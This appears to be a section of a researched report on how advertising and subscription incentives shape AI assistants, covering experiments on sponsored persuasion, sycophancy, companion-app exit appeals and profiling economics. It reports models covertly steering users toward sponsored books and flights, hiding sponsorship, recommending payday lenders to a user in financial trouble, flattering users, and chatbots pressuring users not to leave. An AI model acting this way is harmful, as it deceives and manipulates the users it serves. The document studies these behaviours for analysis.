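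| Group | How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | A search engine listed them first, without labels | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | An assistant showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | An assistant had instructions to steer people toward them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labeled persuasion | The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
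| Subtle persuasion | The assistant also had instructions to hide the steering | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from search placement to chat placement without a sales pitch raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 4.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Adding the instruction to persuade, in the same chat interface, raised the share by another 34.4 points. Nearly all of the increase came from the instruction rather than the conversation. The results were similar for all five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

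Sponsors would have got about 20 of every 100 choices without promotion. Search placement added about 2, and persuasion added about 41. An advertiser who counts every sale of a sponsored book would underestimate persuasion's advantage over search placement. Persuasion led to nearly three times as many total sales, but the difference in added sales is much larger.

An ordinary ad has a sales pitch, but the books in the placement groups had only a better position, so these numbers don't compare a persuasive assistant with an ordinary ad. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared a fixed pitch with a conversation on political questions. A conversation with GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The fixed message therefore had roughly two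 thirds of the conversation's effect. If that held for books, a good written pitch would have raised the 26.8% from chat placement to about 50%, and the conversation would have added only about 11 more points.

Unlike an ad, an assistant can also describe the competing products. In the persuasion group, models praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation. They also described those books at greater length, by 67 words on average, and attached caveats and warnings to the others. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model talked down the alternatives or barely described them. Salvi and colleagues didn't randomize these tactics, so people who were easy to persuade may have had different conversations. But if underselling the alternatives is what works, an ad below an independent answer loses much of the advantage, because the advertiser can't influence how the answer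 describes rival products.

The participants didn't seem to care much which book they got. After choosing, they could keep the book or swap it for $1. Only 30% to 39% of each group kept it, although the average book cost $7.40, and in a pilot almost everyone swapped their book for $2. Salvi and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups in how many kept their book, which they take as a sign that persuaded people really wanted what they had chosen. That may be true, but if most people would give up their choice for a dollar, it was probably easy to change. Someone choosing a mattress or a mortgage has more reason to check the advice.

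The swap also shows that persuasion changed which book people chose without making them more eager to have a book. That would be enough for an assistant paid by advertisers, since each sponsor cares about its own sales. A bookshop that earns about the same on every title would gain much less.

### Labels and concealment

After choosing, participants said whether the system had favored any books and, if so, which ones. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no favoritism. In the persuasion group, only 22.3% noticed any, but those who did were usually right about which books were favored.

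Labels and a warning roughly doubled the detection score but didn't greatly change what people chose. The share choosing sponsored books was 5.7 points lower than with unlabeled persuasion, with a margin of error from a drop of about 12 points to a slight increase. Labels may help somewhat, but more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels without connecting them to the assistant's advice. The models also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The labeled group took part a few weeks after the unlabeled one, so this comparison is slightly less secure than those within the first study.

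When the model had to hide its persuasion, it personalized less and described the other books more fairly, and the share of users choosing sponsored books fell from 61.2% to 40.7%, still well above the 26.8% for chat placement. A company worried about its reputation might accept the smaller gain in return for a lower risk that users notice the persuasion.

Noticing the persuasion doesn't seem to protect people much. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), people chose between two products with help from a GPT-4 shopping assistant that secretly favored one of them. About 61% noticed the steering, far more than in the book experiment, but it still had a significant effect on them. About 36% of all participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favored the other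 product. That figure combines steering in both directions, so the average effect relative to a neutral assistant would be about 18 points. The purchase was also hypothetical, so participants had even less at stake than the book readers.

### Which models go along with a sponsor

A company may not need to order its assistant to persuade users. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to help customers book flights. The operator's instructions suggested favoring certain sponsoring airlines but didn't require it. The models then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one that cost about half as much.

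Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. No customers took part, so the experiment measured what models recommend rather than what people buy. The models tested were available at the start of 2026, and a company can change this behavior with further training.

The models didn't simply maximize the operator's earnings. Maier, Sopa and colleagues replicated this work in *Just Ask for a Table*. In one test, they varied the booking site's commission and the customer's wealth. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5's rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 points. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points.

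Wu and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap when models had to infer a customer's circumstances from details such as occupation. On average, models recommended the more expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who didn't. Personal data could therefore be valuable even if it doesn't make a pitch more convincing, because it helps an assistant judge who can afford the expensive option.

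Some models also promoted sponsors when this was plainly bad for the user. Wu and colleagues instructed ten models to promote payday lenders when necessary for the user's benefit, and described to them a user in serious financial trouble. Nine of the ten recommended the lenders in at least 60% of trials, while Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did. In a separate test, a customer asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Many models mentioned a sponsored alternative, and they didn't disclose the sponsorship in about 65% of those cases. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so fact-checking the assistants wouldn't have revealed the problem.

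The replication tested ten openly available models and two from OpenAI. With the original customer message, the open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53%. Maier and colleagues then added a short request to the message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1% for the open models and to zero for OpenAI's.

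The table probably mattered less than the title suggests, because the request also told the model how to choose. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table cut the rate of sponsored recommendations to 2.4% for the open models and 6.5% for OpenAI's. When asked to act as an independent travel adviser, the open models still recommended the sponsored flight 20% of the time. A clear rule for choosing seems to work better than a general request for impartial advice.

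The exact starting rate is uncertain because it depends on which model classifies the answers. For the open models, two other classifiers gave rates of 65% and 71% instead of 46.9%. The table request brought the rate below 2% with all three classifiers.

This defense suits flights, which are easy to compare on price and schedule. It would be harder to use for novels or for boots that have to fit wide feet. A table can't include products that the assistant never mentions. The customer also has to suspect a problem before using this defense, and the book experiment suggests that most people wouldn't.

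### What personal data adds to persuasion

The best evidence on personalization comes from politics. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after. In some conversations, the model knew the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. In others, the researchers had also trained it on data that included facts such as age, gender and party.

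Personal information made the models only 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and no method of using it added more than 1 point. The average conversation shifted opinions by 9.4 points, so personalization increased the effect by about 5%. Several changes that required no personal information increased persuasion much more.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
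| A conversation instead of a fixed message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal information | 0.4 |

The figure for picking among draft replies applies to openly available models, and the gain was smaller for leading commercial ones. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but were trained differently after the initial stage. A company could therefore make its assistant considerably more persuasive through training, even without meaning to, and without collecting more data about its users.

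More persuasive conversations tended to contain more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but more claims also tended to mean more errors. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but didn't persuade more people.

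It isn't clear how well these results apply to shopping. Someone who has held a view on immigration for years may be harder to persuade than someone choosing between two unfamiliar novels. The methods that work may also differ. Evidence was the most effective approach in the political experiments, while the models promoting books used less analytical language for sponsored titles than for other titles. Personalization might matter more for products, since people differ in what they need from a pair of boots and an assistant can address those needs directly.

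The book experiment offers some support for that idea. Models linked sponsored books to a person's tastes far more often than other books, and people were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the model did this. But the models had no record of the person's past. They used what people told them during the session, which an assistant can learn without keeping any data.

Other studies have found larger effects. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025), the model debated people. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in about two thirds of these debates when it had demographic information about the person it was trying to persuade. Because this figure compares a model with people, it doesn't show how much more persuasive the information made GPT-4.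 Hackenburg and colleagues compared models that had personal information with models that didn't, which is the comparison an assistant company would care about.

Research by Matz and colleagues (2024) is closer to advertising. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) report in *Tailored to you* that in this research, messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles had significantly more influence than unmatched ones, including on how much people were willing to pay. This finding is a reason not to dismiss personalization based on political experiments alone.

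Meguellati and colleagues tested one-line phone ads aimed at people high in openness to new experiences or in neuroticism, a tendency toward worry and negative emotions. GPT-3.5 wrote some of the ads and people wrote the others. Among 400 online workers, those high in openness rated their likelihood of buying after seeing GPT-3.5's ad for open people at 4.14 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.69 for everyone else. Matching ads to neuroticism didn't help. People high in that trait liked the ads aimed at them less than others did, although the difference could be chance.

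Even the result for openness is weak evidence that matching works. It comes from comparing how two kinds of people reacted to the same ad, and people who are open to new things may like any new phone more. A better test would randomly show open people a matched or unmatched ad and compare their reactions. Stated intentions can also differ from behavior. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which changing a chatbot's personality and emotional language affected people's trust and empathy without consistently changing whether they gave to charity.

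A second experiment by Meguellati and colleagues used no personal information. In it, 800 people chose between an ad made by people and one made with AI, and 59% preferred the AI ad. A researcher had helped the AI by choosing the best of several versions. Still, the result suggests that an advertiser can gain from better writing and images without knowing anything about the viewer.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested donation appeals written by language models. Personalized appeals raised more than generic ones in one of its two studies, but appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. An assistant that relies on an outdated memory of a user could mistarget ads in the same way, so a company that personalizes its ads has a reason to keep its records current.

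Nearly all of these experiments use personal data to adjust the wording of a message about a fixed product or issue, but a company can also use data to decide which product to promote. In the book experiment, the sponsored titles were chosen at random, and a model that could choose among sponsors to suit each reader might have done even better. The small effect in politics is therefore weak evidence about the value of data for choosing ads, which the earlier research on prices measures more directly.

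The platform may also find it easier to profit from persuasion than from personal data. In the earlier auction between a boot shop and a clothing chain, personal data raised OpenAI's expected revenue only if it made a click more likely for both advertisers. An assistant that recommended whichever product won the auction could make a click more likely for both without any record of the user's past.

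### Ordinary use and repeat customers

Participants in these experiments had to choose a product or talk about an assigned topic, and most were paid. People using an assistant at home can ignore its advice. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations with an AI outside a study. Shoppers may be more patient when they want something.

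Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, followed people who had agreed to share their browsing and their ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini conversations. They examined what people did after an assistant recommended a brand they hadn't recently searched for or visited. In the following week, 7.2% of people searched for the brand on Google, compared with 2.9% in similar earlier weeks. The share visiting a page for the brand at an online retailer rose from 0.8% to 1.8%.

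That is only one extra visit to a retailer's page per 100 recommendations, although it more than doubles the usual rate. The study didn't record purchases. It also wasn't randomized, so some people may have asked the assistant about a product because they had already decided to shop for it. Visits rose much less for similar brands that the assistant hadn't named, so these earlier decisions are less likely to explain the whole effect. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, which sells analysis of how assistants affect shopping and benefits if the effect looks large.

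Most people went from the assistant to a search engine rather than straight to a shop, so a shop's records would usually credit the search engine with the sale. An assistant company that wanted advertisers to pay for such recommendations would need reports from shops, or some other way to follow people across sites, to show that the recommendations led to sales. A company can therefore have a reason to collect data from other sites even if the data doesn't make its assistant more persuasive.

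The effects of persuasion can outlast the conversation. In one of the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who had talked with GPT-4o about politics still showed 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion a month later. So an assistant could influence a purchase someone makes weeks later, although that influence would be even harder to prove.

However, people who discover that an assistant has been selling to them may trust it less. At the end of the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone reconsider the $1 offer. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, compared with 1.2 points in the search group, a drop that could be due to chance. Meguellati and colleagues cite a study by Tang and colleagues in which people often failed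 to notice personalized ads in a chatbot's answers, but trusted the chatbot less when it disclosed them.

Neither study followed people long enough to see whether they stopped using the assistant, so the results include extra sales but not any later loss of users. Losing a customer's trust may not matter to a shop that sells them a single mattress, but an assistant earns money from people who return every day. Wu and colleagues similarly note that a company has to weigh short-term profit from ads against keeping its users.

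Repeated use could also make people more receptive. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk with an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used a model with memory of earlier conversations, some used one with information from a survey, and the rest used one with no personal information. Over the five days, people changed their views of how competent and useful the AI was and how close they felt to it, mainly because they kept using it rather than because it had more information about them. The study was short and didn't involve selling anything. But if familiarity makes people more willing to take an assistant's advice, a company could gain influence over its regular users without keeping a detailed record of their lives.

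## Evidence that pleasing users pays even without ads

ChatGPT earned money from subscriptions long before it earned any from ads. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that consumer subscriptions brought in about 75% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 60% at the beginning of 2026. Even without advertisers to satisfy, a company that depends on subscriptions needs customers to like its assistant enough to keep paying, and the answers people like aren't always the ones that serve them best.

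### What a subscriber is worth

Companies train assistants partly on users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, this training makes the assistant more agreeable, whether or not the company wants that. Researchers call the tendency to flatter and agree with users "sycophancy".

Memory, which OpenAI uses to choose ads, can also keep customers from leaving. Once an assistant has a year's record of someone's plans, tastes and family, moving to a rival means explaining everything again. Economists call this a switching cost, and it gives companies a reason to store personal details even if they never sell an ad.

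Suppose, to illustrate the value of renewals, that a $20 monthly subscription costs the company $8 in computing and 5% of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber stays for 20 months and brings in $240 after computing costs. If a more flattering model cuts cancellations to 4.5% a month, the average stay rises to about 22 months and the subscriber is worth $267, or 11% more. But people who enjoy an assistant probably use it more. If use rises by 15%, computing costs rise to $9.20 a month, and the subscriber's value falls back to $240.

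Under a flat fee, the most profitable customer pays every month and uses the assistant very little. Answers take so much computing power that OpenAI first offered ChatGPT subscriptions to keep the site usable rather than to make money, according to *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (Bisaha, 2026). Heavy use is still a problem. An AI investor told Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, that competition holds subscription prices down while use per customer is surging.

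Advertising can turn extra use into revenue, but only if the ads earn more than the answers cost. At the ad frequency researchers recorded in ChatGPT and a price of $15 per thousand ad impressions, 100 conversations earn about 4 cents. If each conversation cost a tenth of a cent to run, 100 of them would cost 10 cents, and longer chats would lose money. OpenAI gives free users who opt out of ads a lower message limit, which suggests that it treats messages without ads as an expense. A company without ads therefore has a strong reason to make people want to come back, but a much weaker one to keep them talking once they have what they came for.

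### The update OpenAI withdrew

ChatGPT had no ads in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

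OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what had changed. Late in training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it does so in general.

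OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Its A/B tests, which compare how different groups of users respond to two versions of a product, look at ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how people use the product. The small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call."

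This is strong evidence that an assistant can drift toward flattery without any advertiser involved, since OpenAI had good reason to play down its own part. It is poor evidence about revenue, because the complete update was live for about three days before the rollback began, and only about a tenth of monthly subscribers would have reached a renewal date in that time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." It has since promised to block a launch if testers have serious doubts, even when the A/B tests look good, which should help with flattery that testers can notice.

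### Whether people prefer a flattering model

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments on how users respond. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's verdict on their behavior. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds of conversation.

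In both experiments, people who got the flattering model rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Their trust in it was 6% to 9% higher. These percentages compare average ratings, mostly on a seven-point scale, so the 13% doesn't mean that 13% more people would return.

The comparison also exaggerates the appeal of flattery. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues had told the alternative model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable," rather than to be impartial. Some of the difference must come from people disliking a model that condemned them, and no company is likely to sell such a model.

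*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer comparison, in which 500 people talked briefly with a flattering model, a neutral one and one that challenged them, without labels and in random order. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering model, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging model were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. On these numbers, a company with a single default personality would gain from flattery, but nearly half of its users would have preferred something else.

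Other results suggest that the kind of flattery matters. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people's overall rating of a chatbot's sycophancy was unrelated to whether they intended to use it, but they were less keen to use a chatbot they found obsequious and keener to use one they found excited. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) found that people were about equally satisfied with an affirmative model and a critical one, but somewhat more satisfied with one that matched their own opinion. If that holds generally, to please users an assistant has to learn what each of them thinks, which most people will reveal within the conversation.

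### Appeals at the moment of leaving

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and some try to stop people from leaving. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular apps. It held 200 conversations on each app, exchanging four messages with a chatbot and then saying goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used an emotional appeal to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

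To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with either one of the same appeals or a neutral reply, and rated how likely they were to stop using such an app.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
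|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to go | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every appeal kept people longer, but not because they were enjoying the conversation. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. The needy and forceful replies also made people much more inclined to quit the app. The hint is more troubling because it held people the longest without any measurable backlash. In a third experiment, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't seem to depend on a long relationship or many personal details.

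Apps that show ads, such as PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai, can earn money from an extra 82 seconds of use. For a company that charges a flat fee, the extra time mostly adds computing costs, unless it makes people more likely to return or renew. The experiments didn't follow anyone long enough to find out whether it does. Companion apps also sell emotional attachment, whereas someone who asks an assistant to fix a spreadsheet probably won't spend long saying goodbye.

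### Companies that train for use

Some companies openly train chatbots to get people to use them more. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated goal of increasing the breadth and depth of engagement. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta tested eight new models on real users for a week each, and seven did better than the model they were compared with. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

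Meta trained mainly on the judgments of paid raters, who ranked answers by how engaging they were. It also chose some training examples with software that predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. These tests show that a company can increase use by training for it, but they didn't measure revenue. Meta also makes its money from advertising, so it has more to gain from long conversations than a subscription company does.

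Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash, chose a target closer to renewal. It repeatedly rewrote Ash's instructions to increase the share of users who came back the next day. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) reports eight rounds of testing, each lasting about 48 hours. Adding up the winning versions' results gives a 29.4% improvement, but this is an overestimate because the winner of a noisy test usually owes part of its result to luck. After correcting for this, the paper estimates the gain at 13.2%.

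Slingshot also rejected any version that did worse on a test for sycophancy. If the test works, the company brought more people back without making the chatbot more flattering. So trying to win return visits doesn't have to produce flattery, although it may well do so at a company that doesn't check. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot, and users who return the next day won't necessarily pay next year.

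### From approval to renewal

Approval can rise in the short run without much change in how many people stay. *SERM* (2026) reports a test in which improving a search engine's results cut negative feedback by 1.2% but raised the share of users still active after 14 days by only 0.036%. Search is already a habit for most people, so an assistant's users might respond more strongly. But *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for three weeks, and only 14 people kept using the chatbot afterward, while 40 kept playing the games.

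The best data on what people pay for comes from Egan and colleagues, who used American card records up to April 2026. About 2.9% of consumers were paying for at least one of four major AI services. Depending on the company, only 20% to 45% of customers were still subscribed after a year. IT之家's Chinese news summary of the study, *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), says that OpenAI kept 77% of new subscribers after a month and about 45% after a year, compared with nearly 70% after a year for Netflix and Spotify.

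On those figures, OpenAI loses 23% of new subscribers in the first month and then only about 5% a month. This may be why CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports, from PNC Bank's data, that subscriptions are "getting stickier." Even so, most new subscribers leave within a year.

Egan and colleagues also found that people switch companies more often around major model releases. This suggests that paying customers care about what a model can do, which should push companies to make assistants more capable as well as more pleasant. But *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that card records don't show why anyone left, and that some customers may have come back or paid another way. Nobody has yet compared these records with how flattering each model was.

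The study suggests that small differences in appeal could be worth a lot. IT之家 reports an estimate that a company would lose 46% of its subscribers if it raised its price by 10%. If customers valued a friendlier manner as much as a 2% price cut, or 40 cents off a $20 plan, subscriptions might rise by about 9%. The 9% figure is only an illustration and depends on an economic model of the market, but it shows why a company with impatient customers might care about slightly better ratings.

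So far there is little sign that memory keeps customers from leaving. Egan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are low. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), heavy users of a companion chatbot were more likely to still be using it later, but people who had told it more about themselves were not. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study in which people felt increasingly understood by the flattering model, although it kept no memory between conversations. Memory may matter more in future. Google began connecting Gemini to people's Gmail, photos and search history only in January 2026, too late to have much effect on yearly renewals in the card data.

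If memory does start to make it hard for people to switch assistants, companies will have less need to please them. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, found that cancellations jump when a bank replaces a customer's card and the customer has to renew actively. They estimate that inattention or the trouble of canceling roughly doubles sellers' revenue on average. Someone who keeps paying for an assistant may like its answers, not want to teach another one about their life, or have forgotten about the charge.

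## A worked estimate of the pull on AI assistants

Profiling means choosing ads from a record of someone's past activity, which for an assistant includes past chats. It can raise ad revenue per user but may also drive some users away. A short calculation shows how many users a company can lose before profiling costs more than it earns.

### The break-even point

Let *a* be a company's yearly ad revenue per user without profiling, *p* the targeting premium, and *s* the other revenue it gets from each user, mainly subscriptions. Without profiling, each user brings in *a* + *s*. With profiling, each brings in *a*(1 + *p*) + *s*, but a share *c* of users leave. Profiling pays as long as

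*c* < *ap* / (*a*(1 + *p*) + *s*)

Suppose a company earns $2.50 per user from ads, roughly ChatGPT's level, and $10 per user from other sources. With a premium of 4%, the lowest of the well-known estimates, profiling adds 10 cents per user, and the company loses $12.60 for each user who leaves. It breaks even if 0.8% of its users leave. With the 54% premium from the Chrome experiment, profiling adds $1.35 per user, and the break-even loss rises to 9.7% of users.

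If the company has no other revenue, *a* cancels out and the limit is *p* / (1 + *p*), or 35% for a premium of 54%. Subscriptions lower the limit because a user who leaves also stops paying for the subscription, which profiling did not make more valuable.

### With OpenAI's revenue

The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026) reports that more than half came from businesses, so consumers brought in less than $5 billion. ChatGPT's ads probably earned about $250 million that quarter. Subtracting that leaves at most $4.75 billion for consumer subscriptions. That is $19 billion a year, or about $16 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

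The true figure is probably not far below $16, because the business share had only just passed half. The figure may have risen since then. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives a higher annualized revenue than the third quarter's, which yields about $18 in the same calculation.

The table uses $16 and raises ad revenue from ChatGPT's level to that of a mature ad business. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Facebook earned $3.18 per user per month worldwide in early 2022, or $38 a year. Google earned very roughly $74 per user in 2025. The middle column shows a premium of 10%, which may be more accurate for requests that already name a product.

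| Yearly ad revenue per user without profiling | Premium of 4% | Premium of 10% | Premium of 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 (ChatGPT now) | 0.5% | 1.3% | 6.8% |
| $10 | 1.5% | 3.7% | 17% |
| $38 (Facebook, 2022) | 2.7% | 6.6% | 28% |
| $74 (Google, 2025) | 3.2% | 7.6% | 31% |
| Any amount, if there is no other revenue | 3.8% | 9.1% | 35% |

*Largest share of users a company could lose before profiling stopped paying, with $16 of other revenue per user except in the last row.*

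The first row is somewhat too high because ChatGPT's ad revenue already includes some money from profiling. OpenAI says its ad system may draw on a person's broader use of ChatGPT, depending on their country and settings. If all of the $2.50 included a 54% premium, ads without profiling would earn only $1.62, and the limit would fall from 6.8% to 4.7%. The amounts for Facebook and Google also include money from profiling, so they only indicate how large an ad business can get.

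The $16 is also an average across a minority who pay and a majority who don't. The last row applies to free users who would never subscribe, since they bring in only ad revenue. A Go subscriber pays $96 a year and also sees ads. If profiling drives away one Go subscriber, the company needs the extra ad revenue from 73 other users to make up for the loss, even at the 54% premium. The safest way to profit from profiling is therefore to limit it to people who pay nothing, and ChatGPT's more expensive plans have no ads.

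The formula leaves out computing costs, which push in the same direction. If a free user's answers cost more than their ads earn, the company would be slightly better off if they left, apart from the chance that they subscribe later.

### The same sum for sponsored persuasion

For sponsored recommendations, *p* is the extra ad revenue from letting the assistant argue for a sponsor's product. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book when an assistant promoted it, compared with 22.4% when a search engine listed sponsored books first. If advertisers paid a fixed amount for each sale, that difference would raise revenue by 173%. At ChatGPT's current ad revenue, persuasion would then pay unless it drove away more than 19% of users. At Google's, the limit would be 59%.

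Both limits are upper bounds, because few conversations with an assistant end in a purchase and the search listing contained no sales pitch. If a good written pitch would have persuaded about 50% of people, a persuasive assistant would increase sales by only 22%, and the limit at ChatGPT's current ad revenue would be 2.9%.

A company could also try to hide the persuasion. In the group where the assistant had instructions to hide it, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, 82% more than in the search group, which gives a limit of 10%. Open persuasion still earns more than hidden persuasion unless it leaves the company with about a tenth fewer users. Since only 22.3% of people noticed the open version, a company that looked only at short-term results might not bother to hide it.

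Businesses might leave too. A law firm that uses ChatGPT for research has little reason to care how OpenAI picks ads for free users, but it would care if sponsors could influence answers. Counting business revenue raises *s* to about $32 per weekly user. If businesses left at the same rate as consumers, the 19% limit would fall to 11%. OpenAI therefore has more to lose from selling its answers than a company that earns money only from advertising.

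### How many people leave

These limits are of little use without an estimate of *c*. The largest relevant experiment took place at Pandora, an internet radio service whose free version interrupts the music with ads. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment, which varied the number of ads for almost 35 million listeners between June 2014 and April 2016. Listeners usually heard 3.6 ads an hour, but the experiment randomly assigned some of them to groups that heard as few as 2.7 or as many as 5.0.

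By the last month, each extra ad per hour had reduced total listening by 2.1% and the number of active listeners by 0.9%. Only about 18% of the lost hours came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. The rest came from people listening on fewer days or stopping altogether. For an assistant's ad revenue, the share of use lost is the better measure of *c*, because someone who halves their use sees about half as many ads. For subscription revenue, the better measure is the share of people who stop paying.

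One more ad an hour was an increase of about 28%. If advertisers had paid the same price for each ad, a simple calculation puts the rise in Pandora's ad revenue at about 25%, even after the loss of listening. Goli and colleagues are more cautious, and suggest that Pandora might lose too many listeners if it increased ads for everyone. Their agreement with the company didn't let them discuss the ad revenue figures needed to tell whether the increase would be worthwhile.

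The most useful result for an assistant company is that people reacted slowly. The effect kept growing for more than a year, and a one-month experiment would have found only about a third of it. For example, OpenAI might test more intensive profiling for a month and find that it loses 3% of users. That is well below the 6.8% limit for a high premium, so the change would look profitable. If the loss later tripled to 9%, the change would lose money, and by then OpenAI might have introduced it for everyone.

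Some Pandora listeners paid to escape the ads. Each extra ad per hour raised the share with a $4.99 monthly subscription by 0.14 percentage points, which brought in less than a cent per listener per month. Listeners aged 55 and over were about twice as likely to respond by subscribing as those under 25, who more often left. Paying to escape ads could matter more on ChatGPT, because a free user who moves to Plus brings in $240 a year, as much as the ads shown to 96 free users. A company could lose many free users and still earn more if a few of the others upgraded.

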